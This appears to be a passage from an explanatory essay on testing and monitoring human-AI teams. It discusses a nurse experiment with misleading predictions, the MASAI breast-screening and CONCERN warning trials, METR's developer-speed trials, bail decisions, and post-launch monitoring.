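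Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the red bar led participants to disregard everything else.

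AI Frontiers describes these percentages as changes in concern relative to how well nurses distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. They are not changes in the number of correct decisions. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a difference of 3 points. On the natural reading of that description, a prediction that raises concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8 makes performance 60% better. One that lowers it from 7 to 4 makes performance 100% worse, because the nurse is then no more worried about the emergency patient than unaided nurses are about a non-emergency patient.

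The harm this would do on a ward depends on when she calls for help. If she calls at a rating of 5 or more, a fall from 7 to 4 means she doesn't call. A fall from 10 to 7 also counts as 100% worse, but she still calls.

The model performed poorly on some patients whom unaided nurses assessed easily. Its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge these patients too, even though comparing nurses' unaided results with the model's would have suggested that they could correct it. AI Frontiers reports follow-up analyses suggesting that the nurses didn't reliably recognise when predictions were wrong, and that the AI had changed how they thought rather than reducing their effort. The ratings support the first point better than the second, because nurses may give the same rating whether the prediction changes how they read the chart or they simply copy it.

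The weaker effect of annotations is partly consistent with the fact-checking experiments, in which people did best when they were shown evidence without a verdict. But annotations still misled nurses, even though they are less definite than a prediction.

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements proposed by Morey, Rayo and Woods: evaluators should measure people and AI together, and they should use cases that range from strong to weak AI performance. The researchers add in AI Frontiers that a developer can't make a system safe just by patching the failures a test reveals, since every test misses some. They want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected. Patching also creates a practical problem, because once a developer has adjusted the model to pass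 ten cases, the hospital needs ten new ones.

### Objections to the experiment

The experiment had 462 participants but only ten patients. The researchers could therefore measure the average response to each patient quite precisely, but their figures for the most misleading predictions may depend on only one or two patients, and ten different patients could have produced a different curve. This weakens any estimate of how much harm a typical error does. It weakens the main argument much less, because a few errors that nurses failed to catch are enough to refute the assumption that they will catch them.

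Most participants were undergraduates still in training. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show that experience offers no protection against the model's errors. The researchers reply that, in other studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, however, medical students relied on the model more than physicians did. A hospital can settle the question for itself by testing the nurses who will use the system.

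Nurses on a ward can also do things that participants looking at old records couldn't, such as visiting the bedside, repeating a measurement or asking a colleague. Woods has actions like these in mind when he describes graceful extensibility, so the experiment gives us more evidence about brittleness than about extensibility.

The researchers deliberately chose failures for the test, and they accept that severe ones may be rare in use. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model fails, just as crash tests can't be used to estimate how often drivers crash. The selection may even have made the results too favourable to the AI, because someone who sees several bad predictions among ten cases may become suspicious, whereas a nurse who sees one a month may not.

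For a hospital, the more awkward problem is that the method has no pass mark. A plot can show that accuracy falls by 55 percentage points, but not whether that is acceptable. There probably can't be a general pass mark, because whether a fall is acceptable depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does and how much good the model does the rest of the time.

### From the plot to a decision

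The hospital can combine the test with its own records. Let *f*ₖ be the share of real patients for whom the model performs at level *k*, and *L*ₖ the average cost of the nurses' mistakes at that level. The expected cost per patient is

Σ *f*ₖ × *L*ₖ.

Running the model on past patients gives the shares, and the joint activity test gives the harm. The hospital calculates the total harm for each display, and for having no model, and picks the option with the lowest total. These invented harm figures are per 100 patients, and again count a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless call.

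| Model's performance | No model | Annotations only | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Middling | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Misleading | 40 | 160 | 400 |

Suppose the model is middling for 8% of patients and misleading for 2%. The expected cost per 100 patients is then 21.2 with no model, 19.1 with annotations and 21.4 with the prediction. The prediction helps most when the model is good, but the model's failures cancel that benefit.

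If the middling share stays at 8%, the prediction is the best choice when the model misleads nurses about fewer than 1.1% of patients. Annotations are best between 1.1% and 3.7%. Above that, the nurses should work without the model.

Suppose the hospital runs the model on 5,000 past patients and finds 60 misleading predictions, or 1.2%. The margin of error is about ±0.3 percentage points, so either display should be better than no display, but the hospital can't be sure which of the two is better.

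Woods would object that surprises are not simply a matter of frequency. Old records can't show how often the model will fail on a disease no past patient had, or after an equipment change nobody foresaw. This limits the calculation, but it also suggests how to choose between two nearly equal displays. If the rate of misleading predictions doubled to 2.4%, annotations would still cost less than having no model (19.7 against 21.3), while the prediction would cost more (22.9). The hospital should therefore choose annotations, because their performance falls less steeply as misleading predictions become more common.

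### Testing in defence

Military testers start from the missions a system has to carry out. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance for managers of American weapons programmes, recommends tests that stress a system to the limits of its expected use and sometimes beyond. The Department of Defense (2023) quotes a 2020 instruction that calls for "actual operators" to work through complete scenarios in a controlled setting. By that standard, an experiment with nursing students would be a useful early trial, but the hospital would still have to test its own staff.

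The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the human-machine team and what consequences its errors could have. They must also have an independent set of test data that developers never see, which includes unfamiliar examples and allows for erroneous inputs. These rules tie testing to expected use more closely than joint activity testing does, and a joint activity test would be a good way to satisfy them. But the manual does not cover generative AI, for which the department considered its test procedures immature.

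The Ohio State researchers admit that joint activity tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of a model. They would like developers to run simpler versions on early prototypes. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly advises testing human-machine teaming during development to avoid costly rework.

In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, defence researchers Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) want testers to examine how team members share information and coordinate their work, as well as the final result. They imagine a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot that pulls them out and a medic who treats them. The team might save everyone even though the drone kept sending the robot to the wrong place. In the nurse experiment, testers could have recorded which data each participant looked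 at before and after seeing the red bar.

The best arrangement can also change with the conditions. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a human and an AI shared the work of checking drone footage and choosing roads. When they enlarged the map but kept the density of mines the same, the relative performance of some ways of sharing the work changed greatly. A hospital that compares displays only on easy cases could likewise choose the wrong one for difficult cases. However, the simulated humans followed programmed rules, so the study can't show whether a real operator would notice that the AI had missed a mine.

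## Checking the result in real use

Testing nurses on old records shows a hospital how they rate patients on a screen, but not whether fewer patients will die once the model is on the ward. A nurse on the ward looks after several patients at once and may have to persuade a doctor to come. The model's warning helps a patient only if somebody treats her sooner because of it. A field trial tests all of this together. Researchers randomly choose which staff, wards or cases get the model during ordinary work, then compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

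A field trial can also last long enough for people to change how they use the model. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They propose measuring several effects separately, as these invented figures for radiologists illustrate.

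| Radiologist's experience of the model | Accuracy today |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | 80% |
| Sees its output today for the first time | 85% |
| Has used it all year and sees its output today | 82% |
| Has used it all year but works without it today | 77% |

The model immediately adds 5 percentage points. Habituation then takes away 3, leaving a gain of 2 points after a year. The drop may have occurred because automation bias has grown or because radiologists have tired of the alerts and ignore them. Habituation could also add points if radiologists learn when the model is wrong. The last row shows a loss of skill, since these radiologists now do worse unaided than those who never had the model.

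Many trials randomise cases, so the same person sees the model's advice for some cases and not others. After a year, this could amount to comparing the last two rows, which gives an estimated benefit of 5 points even though introducing the model gained only 2. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising people instead, so that some always have the model, some never have it, and others start or stop at different times.

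### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The best evidence on breast screening comes from MASAI, a trial within Sweden's screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with a model.

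The model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The model therefore never cleared a woman by itself. It also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, as The ASCO Post reports.

| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
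| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the model reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The triage rule probably explains nearly all of this reduction, because if one woman in ten scored 10, readings per woman would fall from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%.

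*Interval cancers* are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial used them as its main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. Contrary to some headlines, they did not show a reduction, because the difference, about 82 women against 93, could easily be chance.

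Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, rose by a statistically significant amount. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the model group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity counts both kinds equally. Even if the model had prevented no interval cancers, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

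The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness is somewhat reassuring, but cancers that would never have mattered are also likely to be small. The next screening round should help show whether the benefit is genuine, because fewer cancers should appear in it if the model found these ones early.

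There is also a limit to how far better reading can reduce interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, they saw no sign of cancer even with hindsight. If the Swedish cancers were similar, catching every cancer with a visible sign would have lowered the interval cancer rate from 1.76 to about 1.2 per 1,000.

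MASAI is strong evidence that this division of work is at least as good as having two radiologists read every mammogram, and takes much less of their time. It is weaker evidence for a unit with one radiologist per mammogram, which has no second reading to cut.

### The CONCERN trial of hospital warnings

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a model that divides judgement differently. CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, whereas most early warning systems rely on vital signs and laboratory results. A nurse who is worried, perhaps because a patient's colour has changed or he seems slightly confused, tends to check him more often than the rules require and to write extra comments.

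Doctors rarely read these comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a paper on the system's design, notes that nurses could circle a value in red on a paper chart or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records offer no equivalent. CONCERN shows everyone on the clinical team a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The icon updates every hour, and nobody has to dismiss it.

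In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to show the icon or continue as usual for a year.

| | With CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays analysed | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |

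After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one fewer death for every 250 patients. Hospital stays were 8.6% shorter. The paper's summary gives 11.2%, but that doesn't match its adjusted ratio of 0.914. Transfers to intensive care rose by 25% after adjustment, as one would expect if doctors were acting sooner.

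This is a remarkably large effect for an icon, especially as earlier warning systems had mixed results, so it matters how the researchers counted deaths. They describe the 181 and 265 as deaths that were a patient's first adverse event. If this left out patients who died after moving to intensive care, the extra transfers would have lowered the count even if no lives were saved. This probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because on the adjusted figures CONCERN led to about 100 more transfers and 100 fewer deaths. Nearly all of the extra patients transferred would have had to die to account for it.

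The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any adverse event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders with very ill patients, this exclusion would have removed some deaths from the CONCERN group only. A count of all deaths in both groups, including those of the excluded patients, would show whether either problem matters.

In MASAI, the radiologist and the model each examine the image, so one can notice something the other has missed. CONCERN relies only on what nurses record about the patient, and it passes on their concern to people who would otherwise not have seen it. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs".

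This makes CONCERN vulnerable in ways that the mammogram model isn't. If nurses trusted a green icon and made fewer extra checks, the icon would stay green because they were checking less. A new rule requiring hourly observations for everyone could make healthy patients look worrying. A hospital that uses such a system has to protect the nurses' independent judgement, because the model has no substitute for it.

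### Software developers with and without AI

Medical trials can count deaths and cancers, but in office work, employers often rely on workers' own reports of their productivity. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed how wrong these reports can be. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks on open-source projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

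That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, and the estimates were in the opposite direction.

| | Change in time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

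METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A participant in the first trial reports doing something similar in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so this may have affected the 2025 result too.

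Suppose every task takes ten hours by hand, and AI cuts one task in five to an hour but makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 18% of the developers' time. If the developers withhold all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

METR also cut the pay for the later trial from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This last design would stop developers from withholding tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

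Asking people is easier but no more reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The best time for a hospital to run a trial of a model is before launch, because once radiologists are used to the model, those who depend on it most may refuse to work without it.

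### The missing model-alone arm

None of these trials included a group in which the model decided alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. MASAI, for example, does not show whether the model would have found as many cancers without a radiologist.

A trial arm in which a model alone decides whether to recall a woman after screening would be ethical only if earlier evidence left genuine doubt about whether she would be worse off. She would also have to consent, and somebody would have to monitor the results closely enough to stop the trial early if necessary. A screening programme could begin with the women at lowest risk, for whom a second look matters least. A model-only arm is much easier to justify in software development, where an AI agent can attempt a copy of the task and a developer can discard the result. It is hard to say what such an arm would be for CONCERN,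 which displays an icon and doesn't treat patients. The nearest equivalent is a rule that calls the emergency team whenever the icon turns red.

A cheaper substitute is to run the model silently. The software records its recommendation for every case, even when nobody sees it, and the researchers score the recommendations later. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of sepsis alerts in five hospitals that compared wards where staff saw the alerts with wards where the software masked them. An analyst can use records like these to find which patients the alerts alone would have identified.

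The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept people's judgements separate from the model's in another way. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's result, and the model acted as a third reader. If the model's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Researchers could therefore follow up some of the cancers that only the model had flagged.

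Silent running can't test a model fairly if the ground truth depends on what people decided. A woman whom only the model would recall doesn't get a biopsy. If she has a slow-growing cancer that nobody finds for three years, the model's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. It is fairly mild in breast screening, since most missed cancers eventually appear, but much worse for a bank deciding on loans, as described earlier, or a judge deciding on bail.

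*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge can release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or require a cash deposit. The court had a risk score, calculated from the person's age and criminal history, and a recommendation that came with it. A mistaken release is visible when the person is arrested for a new crime, but nobody can tell when a judge has demanded cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

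The solution is to show the judge the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Because the choice is random, both halves contain, on average, the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge either correctly releases each of these people or unnecessarily demands cash, and the court can observe only the correct releases. If correct releases fall by 30, unnecessary demands must have risen by 30. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 cases in each half.

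| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 150 | 130 |
| Released, not arrested again | 600 | 570 |
| Cash required | 250 | 300 |

With the score, the judge makes 20 fewer mistaken releases but 30 more unnecessary demands for cash, so there are 10 more errors in total. This is the right answer even though nobody knows how many of the 250 or the 300 demands were unnecessary. If an unnecessary demand is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, the change in harm is

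(change in mistaken releases) − ℓ × (change in correct releases).

Here it is −20 + 30ℓ, so showing the score does good only if ℓ is below two thirds.

The same data can put limits on how the score would do alone. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge released 195 people for whom it recommended cash, and their outcomes are known. If 60 of them were arrested again, the score would have been right about 60 and wrong about 135, making 75 more errors than the judge. The judge also required cash from 89 people for whom the score recommended release, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The score could have been right about all 89, wrong about all 89, or anywhere in between, so overall it would have made between 14 fewer and 164 more errors than the judge. The range narrows when the judge and the score agree more often, and the full method narrows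 it further by using both halves of the trial.

In the results for 1,891 first arrests, showing the judge the score made little difference. The judge departed from its recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and 24% with it, but the error rate did not change significantly. The score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone was clearly preferable to the score alone if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

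These are interim results from one county. The method evaluates each decision only by what would have happened after release. If someone would have been arrested again with or without a cash requirement, demanding cash counts as correct even though it prevented nothing. And because the same judge decided cases with and without the score, using it in some cases may have influenced decisions in the others. An earlier test found no sign of this, but may have been too weak to detect it.

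### Monitoring after launch

A trial tests one version of a model with particular staff and patients. All of these change, so a screening unit has to keep checking after launch that the arrangement still works.

The radiologist's override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is ambiguous. If it falls from 6% to 3%, the model may have improved or she may have stopped checking. The unit should also record how often her overrides are right. When she recalls a woman whom the model would have cleared, tests show within weeks whether she was right, but when she clears a woman whom the model flagged, a missed cancer may take two years to appear. The first year's figures will therefore cover mostly recalls, so the unit should report the two kinds of override separately.

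Override accuracy leaves out the errors she accepted. These can be revealed by the blind test cases described earlier, which are old scans with known results that the model got wrong. If she catches 60 out of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a fall to 50 the next year might be chance. Several radiologists or units could pool their results to get a clearer answer.

The unit also needs to know whether the model or the scans it receives have changed. It can run the same few hundred old scans through the software every month. If the scores change, the software has changed. If they stay the same but the model starts flagging more women, the new scans must differ from the old ones. The cause could be new equipment, as in the earlier example, or more older women attending.

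Overall accuracy can fall even if the people and the model perform as well as before. Suppose the pair correctly judges 96% of women with ordinary breast tissue and 84% of women with dense tissue. If the share with dense tissue rises from 20% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 93.6% to 91.2%. The unit should therefore track each group separately, or it may retrain a model that hasn't deteriorated.

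Logged corrections can be used to retrain the model, but some of them are wrong. If the radiologist overrode the model 300 times and was right 180 times, training on the log would give the model 120 wrong labels. The unit should use biopsy results and later diagnoses as labels where it can. It should also include a random sample of cases where she agreed with the model, because the log of corrections contains none of the errors they shared.

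A successful warning system can make the data used to retrain it misleading. If CONCERN's red icon brings a doctor in time and the patient recovers, the record shows a warning followed by no emergency. A model retrained on such records could learn that similar patients are safe. Developers can reduce this risk by recording what treatment followed each warning and keeping data from before the launch.

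Before a new version of the model replaces the old one, the unit should run it on current cases without showing radiologists its output, and compare the two versions' results. It should then repeat its tests of the radiologist working with the new version.

### When to change the division of work

The unit should decide in advance what would trigger a change to the arrangement, because people are tempted to explain away a bad month. These triggers are examples.

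| Signal | First thing to check | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the fixed set of old scans change | Whether the supplier has updated the software | Go back to the old version until the unit has tested the new one |
| The model flags more than 16 of 200 women two weeks in a row, when 10 is usual | New equipment or a different group of women | Stop using the model on the affected scans |
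| The radiologist catches clearly fewer of the test errors | Her workload and time per mammogram | Give her fewer cases, or have her answer before she sees the model's output |
| Her overrides are wrong clearly more often than right | Whether she knows her record | Have a second radiologist settle disagreements |
| Interval cancers rise among women with one reader | Which scores those women had | Send more women to two readers |

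The limits have to allow for chance. If the model normally flags 5% of women, it will flag more than 16 out of 200 by chance about one week in 40, but two such weeks in a row would be rare. If the true share rose to 9%, the unit would usually notice within about a month.

The unit should respond to some signals by giving the model more to do. If two years of follow-up show that second readings almost never find a cancer in women with a score of 10 whom the first reader cleared, the unit could skip the second reading for a random selection of these women and compare the results. The unit should also name someone who can suspend the model at any time without waiting for a committee, and make sure that enough radiologists are available to read the mammograms without it.
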